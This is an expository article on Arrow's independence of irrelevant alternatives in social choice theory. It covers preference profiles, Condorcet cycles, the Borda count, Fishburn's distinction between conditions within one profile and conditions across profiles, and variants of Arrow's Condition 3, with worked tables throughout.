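# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in social choice: its versions, its weaker forms, and conditions within and across preference profiles

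## Profiles, social rankings and Arrow's theorem

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on methods for combining several people's preferences into a single group ranking. It requires that the order of any two options in the group's ranking depend only on how the members rank those two. The condition belongs to social choice theory, which studies collective decisions and how judgements about the good of a group relate to its members' preferences. Two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, began its formal study in the 1780s, each defending his own voting method. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow instead started from properties that a method ought to have and showed that no method has all of them. Much of the controversy since then has been about independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is one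 of those properties.

### Rankings and profiles

The framework has a fixed set X of alternatives (x, y, z and so on) and a fixed, finite list of people, numbered 1 to n. The alternatives may be candidates in an election or, in welfare economics, whole states of society. Arrow's description of a state includes even the goods each person holds and the labour each person supplies.

Each person i has a ranking Rᵢ of the alternatives, where x Rᵢ y means that i finds x at least as good as y. Arrow assumed two things about it:

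- completeness: for all x and y, either x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x, or both;
- transitivity: if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z.

A relation with both properties is a weak ordering, "weak" because it allows ties. Strict preference, x Pᵢ y, means that x Rᵢ y holds and y Rᵢ x does not. Indifference, x Iᵢ y, means that both hold. Three alternatives have 13 weak orderings: six without ties, six with a tie between exactly two alternatives, and one in which all three tie.

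Such a ranking does not show how strong a preference is. Someone who ranks x, y, z in that order may think y nearly as good as x or nearly as bad as z, and the ranking is the same either way. Arrow left strength out on purpose, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces this view to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis, which left them with only rankings to work with.

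A profile is a list (R₁, …, Rₙ) with one ranking for each person. With three people and three alternatives, there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles. One of these describes the three people's actual preferences, and the rest describe preferences they might have had over the same alternatives. Arrow needed all of them because he wanted a procedure that a group could choose before anyone knew its members' preferences.

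A social welfare function f is a rule that assigns a social ranking, complete and transitive, to every profile in its domain. R without a subscript stands for the social ranking f(R₁, …, Rₙ), and P and I stand for its strict part and its ties. Any assignment of rankings to profiles counts as a rule, however arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that with k profiles and l possible outcomes for each, there are lᵏ functions. For three people and three alternatives, that makes 13 to the power 2,197, a number with 2,448 digits. Arrow's conditions are a way to search these functions without checking each one.

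### Arrow's conditions and the theorem

The conditions below have the form that became standard after Arrow revised them for the 1963 second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

Unrestricted domain requires that the domain of f contain every logically possible profile, that is, every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of weak orderings of X. The argument for it is that a group that knows nothing in advance about its members' preferences needs a rule that works whatever those preferences are. Arrow accepted that this argument is weaker when more is known. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own slice, the rule need not cover profiles in which someone prefers a smaller slice.

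Social ordering requires R to be a weak ordering at every profile in the domain. Arrow made it part of the definition of a social welfare function, as the definition above does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists it as a separate condition, which makes it easier to see what happens without it.

The Pareto condition, or unanimity, covers cases where everyone agrees. If x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.

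Non-dictatorship requires that there be no dictator, a person k such that, for every profile and every pair x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y. A dictator's strict preferences always prevail, but other people can still affect the social ranking of two alternatives when the dictator is indifferent between them.

Let (R₁, …, Rₙ) and (R′₁, …, R′ₙ) be two profiles, with social rankings R and R′. Suppose every individual ranks x and y the same way in both, so that for each i, x Rᵢ y if and only if x R′ᵢ y, and y Rᵢ x if and only if y R′ᵢ x. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the social ranking of x and y also be the same in both, so that x R y if and only if x R′ y, and y R x if and only if y R′ x. IIA is an interprofile condition because it relates the social rankings at two profiles, whereas one can check social ordering and the Pareto condition at each profile separately.

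The following pair of profiles shows what the condition does and does not constrain. Each entry lists the alternatives from best to worst.

| Person | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Person 1 ranks A above C in both profiles, and persons 2 and 3 rank C above A in both. IIA therefore requires the social ranking of A and C to be the same in both profiles. All three people have reversed their ranking of A and B, so IIA does not constrain how the social rankings of that pair in the two profiles are related.

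Arrow's theorem states that if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, at least two, then no social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition, non-dictatorship and IIA together. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, states the same result positively for rankings without ties, both individual and social: on the full domain, the rules that satisfy unanimity and independence are exactly the dictatorships.

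The theorem's size requirements exclude cases where its conclusion fails or is trivial. With only two alternatives, a person's ranking of x and y is the person's whole ranking, so IIA holds trivially and majority voting satisfies Arrow's other conditions. With only one person, the Pareto condition by itself makes that person a dictator. Bonifacio's argument also needs a finite population. It picks a profile where as few people as possible share the social ranking, and shows that if more than one person shared it, changing one person's ranking would yield a profile where fewer do. Removing one person from an infinite group need not make the group smaller, so this argument fails for an infinite population. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many people there need not be an individual dictator.

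It also takes all of the conditions to produce the impossibility, since a suitable rule exists as soon as any one of them goes:

- Without non-dictatorship, f can copy the ranking of one chosen person at every profile.
- Without the Pareto condition, f can assign one fixed ranking to every profile. Arrow called this the Platonic case, in which the social good owes nothing to what people want.
- Without unrestricted domain, majority voting can succeed. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters always produce a majority ordering if the options lie along a single line, such as left to right, and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite point.
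- Without social ordering, majority voting is available on the full domain.
- Without IIA, the Borda count is available.

### Majority voting and the cycle

Pairwise majority voting ranks x above y if more people strictly prefer x to y than strictly prefer y to x, and ties them if the numbers are equal. It satisfies IIA because the group's ranking of x and y depends only on individual preferences between x and y. It also satisfies the Pareto condition and non-dictatorship. However, the pairwise results may not form a ranking, as Condorcet discovered in 1785.

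The first profile in the table above is the standard example. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Transitivity would then put A above C, but persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces the cycle A P B, B P C and C P A. There is no best alternative, since each one loses to another by two votes to one. Arrow opened his 1950 article with this profile and suggested disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options. The same cycle arises in a larger electorate split into three equal blocs with these preferences.

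At the second profile, B beats A, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, which gives the ranking B, C, A. C beats A at both profiles, as IIA requires. The same procedure therefore produces a ranking at this profile but a cycle at the first, and a group that has to choose its procedure in advance cannot know which it will get.

Writers differ over which condition majority rule violates when it produces cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates social ordering from the definition of f, so it says that majority rule violates social ordering. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, keeps transitivity in the definition, which makes majority rule a social welfare function only on domains without cycles, so he says that it violates unrestricted domain. The two accounts differ only in where they put the transitivity requirement, but this can confuse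 a reader who moves between them.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that the cycle is not peculiar to majority voting. Any method that produces a complete comparison of every pair at every profile, and satisfies the Pareto condition, IIA and non-dictatorship, produces a cycle at some profile. They also prove the stronger result that at some profile the cycle runs through all the alternatives. A cycle among three candidates out of ten could still leave a fourth candidate ahead of everyone, whereas a cycle through all ten leaves no first, last or intermediate place.

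### The Borda count

Borda's method gives up IIA and keeps the rest. With m alternatives, each voter gives m points to the alternative ranked first, m − 1 to the second, and so on down to 1 for the last. The social ranking follows the totals. For voters without ties, the score of x is the sum over all voters i of

1 + (the number of alternatives that i ranks below x).

Some authors use a scale from m − 1 down to 0, which lowers every alternative's total by one point per voter and leaves the social ranking unchanged. If a voter ranks some alternatives as tied, the points for the places they occupy can be split among them.

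The Borda count never produces a cycle because it ranks alternatives by their point totals. At Condorcet's profile, A, B and C each get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points and tie. No single voter always prevails, and the Pareto condition holds because if everyone ranks x above y, x gets more points than y from every ballot.

An example from Maskin shows the failure of IIA. With three alternatives, a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. In the first profile, 45% of voters rank x above z above y, and 55% rank y above x above z. In the second profile, the 45% move z from the middle to the bottom, and the 55% keep the same ranking. The scores are per hundred voters.

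| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of voters | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55% of voters | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| Score of x | 3·45 + 2·55 = 245 | 3·45 + 2·55 = 245 |
| Score of y | 1·45 + 3·55 = 210 | 2·45 + 3·55 = 255 |
| Score of z | 2·45 + 1·55 = 145 | 1·45 + 1·55 = 100 |
| Social ranking | x, y, z | y, x, z |

In both profiles, the 45% all prefer x to y and the 55% all prefer y to x, yet the social ranking of x and y reverses from one profile to the other.

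According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, an alternative's Borda score, on the scale that ends at 0, equals the total number of votes it would receive in head-to-head contests against each of the others. Against x, alternative y receives 55 votes per hundred in both profiles. Against z, it receives 55 in the first profile and all 100 in the second. The reversal comes from these 45 extra votes, which account for y's entire gain from 210 to 255 even though x is not in that contest. Pairwise majority voting, in which each contest is decided separately, gives the ranking y, x, z in both profiles.

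Under the Borda count, a single voter can reverse the result between two candidates without changing how they rank those two. Suppose that one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although all three voters still rank A and B as they did before. The first voter prefers A, and so benefits from the change even if it is insincere. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his method for honest people.

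The reversal in Maskin's example violates IIA. Whether this is a defect is disputed, and Maskin himself thinks that IIA is too demanding here. The violation appears only when the two profiles are compared. At the first profile, the social ranking x, y, z is complete and transitive, and it respects the one preference that all the voters share, for x over z. The same is true of y, x, z at the second. IIA thus differs from a condition such as Pareto, which a rule can violate at a single profile.

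## Fishburn's distinction: conditions within one profile and across profiles

The American mathematician Peter Fishburn named the two kinds of condition. An intraprofile condition restricts the social ranking at each profile separately, while an interprofile condition restricts how the social rankings at two or more profiles are related. Fishburn set out the distinction in his 1973 book, *The Theory of Social Choice*, and used the first term in the title of an *Econometrica* article that year, *Transitive Binary Social Choices and Intraprofile Conditions*. Endriss (2024), in *What's in an axiom?*, a talk on classifying conditions in social choice theory, credits him with drawing the distinction first, but marks the attribution with a question mark.

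Fishburn's short monograph *Interprofile conditions and impossibility* (1987) surveys the work that grew out of Arrow's theorem, with a focus on how each kind of condition contributes to impossibility results.

### Fishburn's classification

Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) explain in their working paper *What's in an axiom?* that Fishburn sorted conditions by logical form. Some writers instead sort them by purpose, for example into those about efficiency and those about equal treatment.

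His scheme separates universal conditions from existential ones. A universal condition makes a demand at every profile, or on all profiles that stand in a certain relation to each other. An existential condition demands that there be some profile at which a certain thing happens. Fishburn applied the words "intraprofile" and "interprofile" only to universal conditions. He also divided the intraprofile conditions into active ones, which "involve specific conditions on contents", and passive ones. Endriss gives these examples, which concern voting rules that select one or more winners:

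| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Intraprofile, active | Pareto: an alternative does not win if everyone prefers some other alternative to it. Condorcet: an alternative that beats every other by a majority is the only winner. |
| Intraprofile, passive | Resoluteness: there is exactly one winner. |
| Interprofile | Anonymity: the outcome stays the same if people exchange rankings with each other. Reinforcement: if two separate groups have winners in common, exactly those alternatives win when the groups vote together. |
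| Existential | Non-imposition: every alternative is the only winner at some profile. |

Endriss treats an intraprofile condition as passive only if it constrains the outcome at every profile. Resoluteness does this, but the Pareto condition constrains only profiles at which everyone prefers one alternative to another. Condorcet's profile (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B) has no such pair, so the Pareto condition permits any of the 13 social rankings there. Among Arrow's conditions, social ordering also constrains the outcome at every profile.

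Endriss also counts how many profiles a condition constrains at a time. Intraprofile conditions constrain one. Anonymity and IIA each constrain two, and reinforcement constrains three, one for each of the two groups and one for the combined electorate. A typical existential condition constrains all profiles at once.

### A test by recombination

Endriss and Schmidtlein find Fishburn's account intuitively convincing but point out that it lacks a precise definition of the classes. The following test, which is an elementary illustration and not Fishburn's own, makes the line between the classes exact. A condition is intraprofile if, whenever two rules f and g with the same domain satisfy it, so does every rule h that gives, at each profile, either f's social ranking or g's. The choice between f and g can vary freely from profile to profile.

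The Pareto condition passes. If everyone prefers x to y at some profile, f and g both rank x above y there, so h, which copies one of them, does too. Social ordering also passes, because at each profile h takes its whole ranking from f or g, and both rankings are complete and transitive.

IIA fails the test for a condition within one profile. Let f copy person 1's ranking at every profile and let g copy person 2's. Both rules satisfy IIA, because the social ranking of any pair depends only on how one person ranks that pair. The table applies both rules to the two profiles from the discussion of Arrow's conditions.

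| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Person 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |
| f, which copies person 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| g, which copies person 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| h, which follows f and then g | A, B, C | C, A, B |

No voter's ranking of A and C changes between the two profiles. Rule f puts A above C at both, and rule g puts C above A at both. Rule h puts A above C at the first profile and C above A at the second, which IIA forbids. Neither of h's rankings violates IIA by itself, since each is the output of some rule that satisfies IIA.

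Anonymity fails in a similar way. Let f be the Borda count and let g rank alternatives by their number of first places. Neither rule depends on who holds which ranking. Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank A, B, C and person 3 ranks B, C, A. The Borda count gives A and B 7 points each and C 4 points, so f ties A and B. A has two first places and B has one, so g ranks A above B. Now let persons 1 and 3 exchange rankings. If h uses f before the exchange and g after it, h ties A and B at the first profile but ranks A above B at the second, although both profiles contain the same three rankings.

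Non-dictatorship also fails, because it requires that for each person there is at least one profile at which society does not adopt one of that person's strict preferences. It does not link the social rankings at different profiles, but recombining two rules that meet the requirement can produce one that does not. Let f copy person 1 everywhere except at the first profile in the table, where it copies person 2. Let g copy person 1 everywhere except at the second profile, where it also copies person 2. Neither rule has a dictator, since each overrides person 1 at one profile and overrides the other two people elsewhere. But a rule that follows g at the first profile and f at all the others copies person 1 everywhere, which makes person 1 a dictator.

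For Arrow's conditions, the results are as follows.

| Condition | Test | Class | Profiles needed to prove a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social ordering | passes | intraprofile | one |
| Pareto | passes | intraprofile | one |
| IIA | fails | interprofile | two |
| Non-dictatorship | fails | existential | every profile at which the dictator has a strict preference |

With three people and three alternatives, the last entry is 2,028 of the 2,197 profiles, because the dictator is indifferent among all three alternatives at only 169. Proving that a rule satisfies non-dictatorship can be much quicker. For the Borda count, Condorcet's profile is enough, because all three alternatives tie there and so none of the three people gets the strict ranking they want.

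Unrestricted domain is not in the table because it determines which profiles are in the domain and does not restrict the social rankings at those profiles. If f and g are defined at every profile, so is h.

### The test and a formal definition

Schmidtlein and Endriss (2023), in *Voting by Axioms*, treat a condition as the set of rules that satisfy it, which allows conditions to be compared regardless of their wording. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, build on this work to define intraprofile conditions. They call a condition intraprofile if one can list the acceptable outcomes for each profile so that a rule satisfies the condition exactly when its outcome at every profile is on that profile's list.

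Their smallest example has two profiles and two possible outcomes, y₁ and y₂, which makes four possible rules. Two of these rules satisfy the condition that the outcome at the first profile is y₁. This condition is intraprofile because a list can express it by allowing only y₁ at the first profile and both outcomes at the second. The other two-rule condition in the example is that the outcomes at the two profiles differ. Between them, the two rules that satisfy it give each outcome at each profile, so a list that admits both rules must allow both outcomes at both profiles. That list also admits the two rules that give the same outcome at both profiles, so no list captures the condition, and it is interprofile.

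When the number of profiles is finite, this definition and the recombination test agree. If a list captures the condition, then the outcomes of f and g are on the list at every profile, and so are those of any h that copies one or the other at each profile. Conversely, suppose that a condition passes the test, and list every outcome that some satisfying rule gives at each profile. Let h be any rule whose outcomes are all on this list. At each profile, some satisfying rule then agrees with h. Start with a satisfying rule that agrees with h at the first profile, replace its outcome at the second profile with that of a satisfying rule that agrees with h there, and continue through the remaining profiles until the result is h. Each replacement combines two satisfying rules, so each result, including h, satisfies the condition.

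Under this definition, a condition that only one rule satisfies is always intraprofile, because combining a rule with itself gives the same rule. "Use the Borda count" is therefore an intraprofile condition, which may seem odd. Abramowitz and Mattei discuss the same point for plurality rule, under which the alternative with the most first places wins. One can check that the plurality winner won from the profile and the outcome alone, but to know that the group used plurality rule, one would also have to know what it would have chosen at every other profile.

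An intraprofile condition can also imply an interprofile one. For example, the condition that the social comparison of every pair must agree with the majority is intraprofile, because one can check it at each profile separately. Any rule that satisfies it compares pairs by majority voting and therefore also satisfies IIA, an interprofile condition.

Joining conditions with "or" can also produce a condition of a different class, as Abramowitz and Mattei show with an abstract example. Dictatorship is a concrete example. "Person 1 is a dictator" is an intraprofile condition, since it requires at each profile that society adopt all of person 1's strict preferences. So is "person 2 is a dictator". But "person 1 or person 2 is a dictator" is not intraprofile, because f and g in the table above both satisfy it, while h, which follows person 1 at one profile and person 2 at the other, does not.

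### Why interprofile conditions are central to impossibility results

Suppose that all the conditions on a list are intraprofile, and that at every profile at least one social ranking satisfies them all. Then a rule that picks one such ranking at each profile satisfies the whole list. Intraprofile conditions can therefore be incompatible only if some profile has no ranking that satisfies them all. Abramowitz and Mattei call such a profile an impasse.

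Condorcet's profile is an impasse for two intraprofile conditions, social ordering and agreement with the majority on every pair. No profile is an impasse for social ordering and the Pareto condition, because any single person's ranking satisfies both. Adding non-dictatorship does not create a conflict, since rule h in the table satisfies all three conditions if it copies person 1 or person 2 at each of the remaining profiles. Nobody is a dictator under h, because it overrides persons 2 and 3 at the first profile, where both prefer C to A, and person 1 at the second, where person 1 prefers A to C.

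Arrow's impossibility therefore needs IIA, which requires the same decision on a pair at every profile where each person's preference over that pair is the same. With three people, each of whom can prefer either alternative or be indifferent, there are 27 patterns of preference over a pair. A rule that satisfies IIA gives one answer for each pattern. Three alternatives form three pairs, so 81 answers determine the rule at all 2,197 profiles.

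The decision that h makes at the first profile shows how far a single answer reaches. There, society ranks A above C although only person 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A. The same pattern of preferences over A and C occurs at 125 profiles, and IIA requires A above C at every one of them. Among these is the profile at which person 1 ranks A, C, B and the others both rank C, B, A. Three steps then extend person 1's power to another pair:

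1. IIA puts A above C, because the pattern over A and C is the same as before.
2. The Pareto condition puts C above B, because everyone prefers C to B.
3. Transitivity puts A above B.

Only person 1 prefers A to B here. By IIA, A must then be above B at every other profile where person 1 prefers A to B and the other two prefer B to A. The argument uses the Pareto condition and transitivity within one profile, and IIA to apply a result from an earlier profile to this one and then extend the new result to other profiles. Many proofs of Arrow's theorem repeat steps of this kind until they show that one person prevails on every pair.

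### A domain with only one profile

If the domain contains a single profile, every social ranking satisfies IIA. The two profiles that IIA compares must then be the same, so it requires only that the social ranking of x and y equal itself.

The Borda count, for instance, satisfies IIA on a domain that contains either of Maskin's two profiles alone, but violates it on a domain that contains both, because its ranking of x and y reverses between them.

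A larger domain can also leave IIA without content if no two of its profiles agree on any pair. For example, a domain could consist of Condorcet's profile and the profile in which all three people reverse their rankings. Everyone's preference on every pair differs between the two, so IIA never applies, and any two social rankings satisfy it.

Non-dictatorship still restricts the voting rule on a one-profile domain, but it loses much of its meaning. Aanund Hylland observed in 1986, in a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a dictator in this setting is just a person whose preferences match the social preferences at the only profile considered. The decision may have been perfectly democratic. At the second profile in the table above, majority voting gives B, C, A, which is also person 3's ranking. If that profile is the whole domain, person 3 counts as a dictator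 under majority rule, despite having one vote like everyone else.

Theorists disagree about whether a theory of social choice should link different profiles at all. Economists who work with a single profile need a substitute for IIA, and they usually use single-profile neutrality, which compares different pairs of alternatives at the same profile.

### Choosing from different menus

A change in the available alternatives is easy to confuse with a change of profile. Call the set of available alternatives a menu. Given a social ranking R, the choice from a menu S consists of the best alternatives in it:

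C(S) = {x in S : x R y for every y in S}.

A social welfare function assigns each profile one ranking R, which determines the group's choice from every menu. If R ranks B first, C second and A third, the group chooses B from the full menu and C if B is unavailable. The menu changes between these two choices, but everyone's preferences and the social ranking stay the same. Arrow's own illustration of independence, in which a candidate dies after the voting, also seems to change the menu rather than the profile.

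*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) makes this explicit with a rule that takes both a profile and a menu. Once the profile is fixed, the rule is a function from menus to choices. The rule satisfies a condition on such functions if the function for every profile satisfies it. Conditions on consistency between menus therefore pass the recombination test, as long as at each profile h matches f on all menus or g on all menus.

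Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, discuss two of these conditions:

- Contraction consistency: an alternative chosen from a menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- Expansion consistency: an alternative chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two combined.

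Sen proved that, with finitely many alternatives, a way of choosing from menus satisfies both conditions if and only if some fixed relation R generates its choices through the formula above. Choices based on a fixed social ranking therefore always satisfy both, including choices based on the Borda ranking of all the alternatives. But the Borda count violates IIA, so consistency between menus at each profile does not guarantee IIA.

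A voting method can also be inconsistent between menus at a single profile. Holliday and colleagues show this with Condorcet's profile and a method that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and follows the majority when there are two candidates. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings, held by different voters. The set of winners must stay the same because the method treats voters alike, but its members must also be renamed because the method treats candidates alike. The only non-empty set that meets both requirements is the set of all three candidates. B is therefore among the winners from the full menu but loses to A by two votes to one when the menu is only A and B, which violates contraction consistency.

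The classification depends on what counts as a profile. Holliday and colleagues let the set of candidates vary and treat the voters' rankings of a smaller set as a separate profile, so in their notation contraction consistency relates the outcomes at two profiles. But they obtain the second profile by deleting candidates from the first, so no voter changes their ranking of the remaining candidates. The question does not arise in Arrow's framework, where the set of alternatives is fixed.

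## Arrow's independence condition for pairs and for choice sets

Arrow's version of IIA, Condition 3 in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, concerns what a group chooses from a set of available alternatives, or menu, which he called an environment. He did not state the condition in the pairwise form that later became standard.

### Condition 3 and its equivalence with the pairwise version

Let R and R′ be the social rankings for two profiles. Let C(S) be the set of best alternatives in S according to R, and C′(S) the set according to R′. For every set S and every two profiles in the domain, Condition 3 requires that C(S) = C′(S) if each individual orders the members of S the same way in both profiles.

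Condition 3 is trivial for sets with one member, which leave nothing to choose, and for the whole of X, since two profiles that agree on all of X are the same profile. With three alternatives, then, only the pairs matter. With four or more, the condition also covers triples and larger sets, but it is still equivalent to the pairwise version. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) proves this equivalence. The proof for social rankings follows.

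Suppose first that Condition 3 holds and that each person ranks x and y the same way in both of two profiles. Let S be the pair {x, y}. Society's choice from S is x alone if x P y, y alone if y P x, and both if they tie, so the choice determines the social ranking of x and y. Condition 3 makes the choice the same in both profiles, so the social ranking is the same too.

Now suppose that the pairwise version holds and that each individual ranks the members of some set S the same way in both profiles. Then the social orderings R and R′ rank every pair in S the same way. An alternative belongs to C(S) exactly when no other member of S is above it in R, and C′(S) is defined in the same way from R′, so C(S) = C′(S).

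The proof relies on a single social ranking determining the choice from every menu. Suppose a group instead removes every alternative outside S from the ballots and applies the Borda count to the rest. The choice from S then depends only on how individuals order the members of S, as Condition 3 requires. But as Holliday and Pacuit point out, any rule satisfies the condition when used this way, so the condition no longer restricts anything. No single ranking yields all four choices that this procedure makes at Condorcet's profile (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B): A from {A, B}, B from {B, C}, C from {C, A}, and all three from the full set.

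Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, study a stronger condition. They describe individuals, like the group, by their choices, so each person has a view about which alternatives are choosable from every menu. Under their condition, whether the group can choose x from a menu must depend only on individuals' views about whether x is choosable from that menu. Condition 3 is more permissive because it lets the group's choice depend on everyone's whole ordering of the menu. Kretz and Puppe find that impossibility results under their condition depend crucially on how much consistency is required between choices from different menus.

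Livson and Prokopenko define pairwise IIA as the condition that a social welfare function consists of a separate function for each pair of alternatives, which takes people's preferences over that pair and returns a comparison. These functions can differ, so IIA alone would allow a rule to compare x and y by majority vote and let person 1's preference decide between x and z. Neutrality is the further condition that the function is the same for every pair.

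### A stronger condition under the same name

Some writers state IIA in a shorter form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels I*. For all x and y and every two profiles, it requires that if x Rᵢ y exactly when x R′ᵢ y for each individual i, then x R y exactly when x R′ y.

The shorter form, I*, omits the requirement that y Rᵢ x also hold for the same people in both profiles. Because x Rᵢ y is true both of someone who strictly prefers x and of someone who is indifferent, I* can apply to two profiles in which people's preferences over x and y differ, so it constrains the rule in more cases than IIA does. I* also implies IIA, because when everyone's preferences over the pair are the same in both profiles, I* applies to x and y in both orders.

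Majority voting, the usual example of a rule that satisfies IIA, violates I*:

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | prefers x to y | indifferent |
| Person 2 | prefers x to y | indifferent |
| Person 3 | prefers y to x | prefers y to x |
| Majority result | x wins, two to one | y wins, one to nil |

Persons 1 and 2 find x at least as good as y in both profiles, and person 3 does so in neither. I* therefore requires the social ranking to place x at least as high as y in both profiles or in neither, but majority voting places it at least as high only in the first. IIA does not apply, because two people rank x and y differently in the two profiles.

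The encyclopedia gives a reason to reject I* as a requirement. Let S be a well-tried status quo and T a reform. A cautious society might rank T above S when everyone strictly prefers T, but S above T when everyone is indifferent, because it thinks change should bring some benefit. I* forbids this policy, although IIA permits it.

If nobody is ever indifferent between two alternatives, the two conditions are equivalent, because the omitted requirement follows from the one that remains. If indifference is possible, a version of Arrow's theorem that assumes I* is still true but excludes fewer rules.

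### Changing one ballot at a time

In 2014, John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn found another condition that is equivalent to IIA when voters submit rankings without ties. They call it unilateral flip independence. Under this condition, if one voter swaps two adjacent alternatives on their ballot and nothing else changes, the social ranking may change only in how it ranks those two alternatives.

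IIA implies this condition because swapping two neighbours changes nobody's ranking of any other pair. For the converse, one can get from either of two profiles that agree on a pair to the other by a series of such swaps. Take Condorcet's profile and the profile B, A, C; C, A, B; B, C, A, which agree on A and C. Five swaps lead from the first to the second:

1. Person 1 swaps A and B, giving B, A, C.
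2. Person 2 swaps B and C, giving C, B, A.
3. Person 2 swaps A and B, giving C, A, B.
4. Person 3 swaps A and B, giving C, B, A.
5. Person 3 swaps B and C, giving B, C, A.

No step swaps A and C, so their social ranking cannot change. The same method works in general because one can turn any ordering into any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent alternatives that the two orderings rank differently, and a pair on which they agree never needs to be swapped. Unrestricted domain matters here because the rule has to be defined at every profile along the way.

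Patty and Penn see this result as a basis for the normative appeal of IIA, though they find IIA compelling for decisions that weigh several criteria rather than for elections. Holliday and Pacuit reply with a counterexample. In it, three voters submit the rankings A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats B and C, and B beats C, each by two to one, so there is no cycle and A is clearly ahead of B. The second voter then swaps A and C, which produces Condorcet's profile. A rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must then tie all three candidates. A therefore loses its place above B because of a swap that did not involve B.

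Holliday and Pacuit blame IIA because they think it ignores context. A's margin over B is the same at both profiles, but in their view, whether that margin is large enough to count as a defeat depends on whether the electorate's preferences as a whole are coherent. Keeping IIA means giving up either equal treatment or the majority's verdict at the first profile, and both are hard to give up in an election.

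### The dead candidate

Arrow first argued for Condition 3 with an example in which voters file their rankings of several candidates and then one of the candidates dies. He held that the group should blot out the dead candidate's name and consider only the rankings of the others, because the result would otherwise depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He then presented Condition 3 as the same idea "alternatively stated".

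However, nobody's preferences change in the story. It involves one profile and two menus, whereas Condition 3 compares two profiles on one menu.

Arrow's second example has the same difficulty. It applies the Borda count to three voters and four candidates, before and after y is removed.

| | All four candidates | Without y |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | x, y, z, w | x, z, w |
| Voter 3 | z, w, x, y | z, w, x |
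| Score of x | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |
| Score of y | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | |
| Score of z | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| Score of w | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Winner | x | x and z tie |

Arrow thought that removing y should not affect the result, especially since every voter ranks y below x. In his framework it does not, because C(S) is the set of best members of S according to the ranking of all the alternatives. That ranking is x, z, y, w, so x remains the only choice from x, z and w. The tie appears only if the group recounts the ballots without y, which a framework with a fixed set of alternatives does not allow.

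Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his condition with a different one. Paramesh Ray made a similar criticism that year and distinguished several notions of independence that earlier writers had sometimes conflated. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman argued in 1991 that Arrow had not confused the conditions. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that Arrow had in mind rules that also apply to elections with fewer candidates, a reading they compare to Bordes and Tideman's. On this reading, a recount without the missing candidates must always rank the remaining ones as the original count did.

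This requirement implies IIA. If each voter ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, striking out every other candidate leaves identical ballots, so the recounts give the same result. Each recount must agree with its profile's original ranking of x and y, so the two original rankings agree on that pair.

Under this reading, Arrow's examples are relevant to IIA, but the argument requires the premise that a recount never changes the order of the surviving candidates. Holliday and Pacuit do not find that premise in the story. They think the story shows at most that a group should recount when a candidate dies, which it can do under any rule, including the Borda count.

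Later work gives the two ideas separate names. Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, study rules that take a profile and a menu and return the chosen alternatives. They define two conditions:

- Independence of infeasible alternatives: if two profiles agree on S, the choice from S is the same at both.
- Independence of losing alternatives: if some of the alternatives chosen from the full set X belong to S, then the choice from S consists of exactly those alternatives.

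Arrow's definition corresponds to the first condition, but his examples are violations of the second. The Borda count violates the first condition if the group ranks all the alternatives once and then picks the best available one, as in Maskin's example, and it violates the second if the group recounts for each menu, as in Arrow's table. In each case, it satisfies the other condition.

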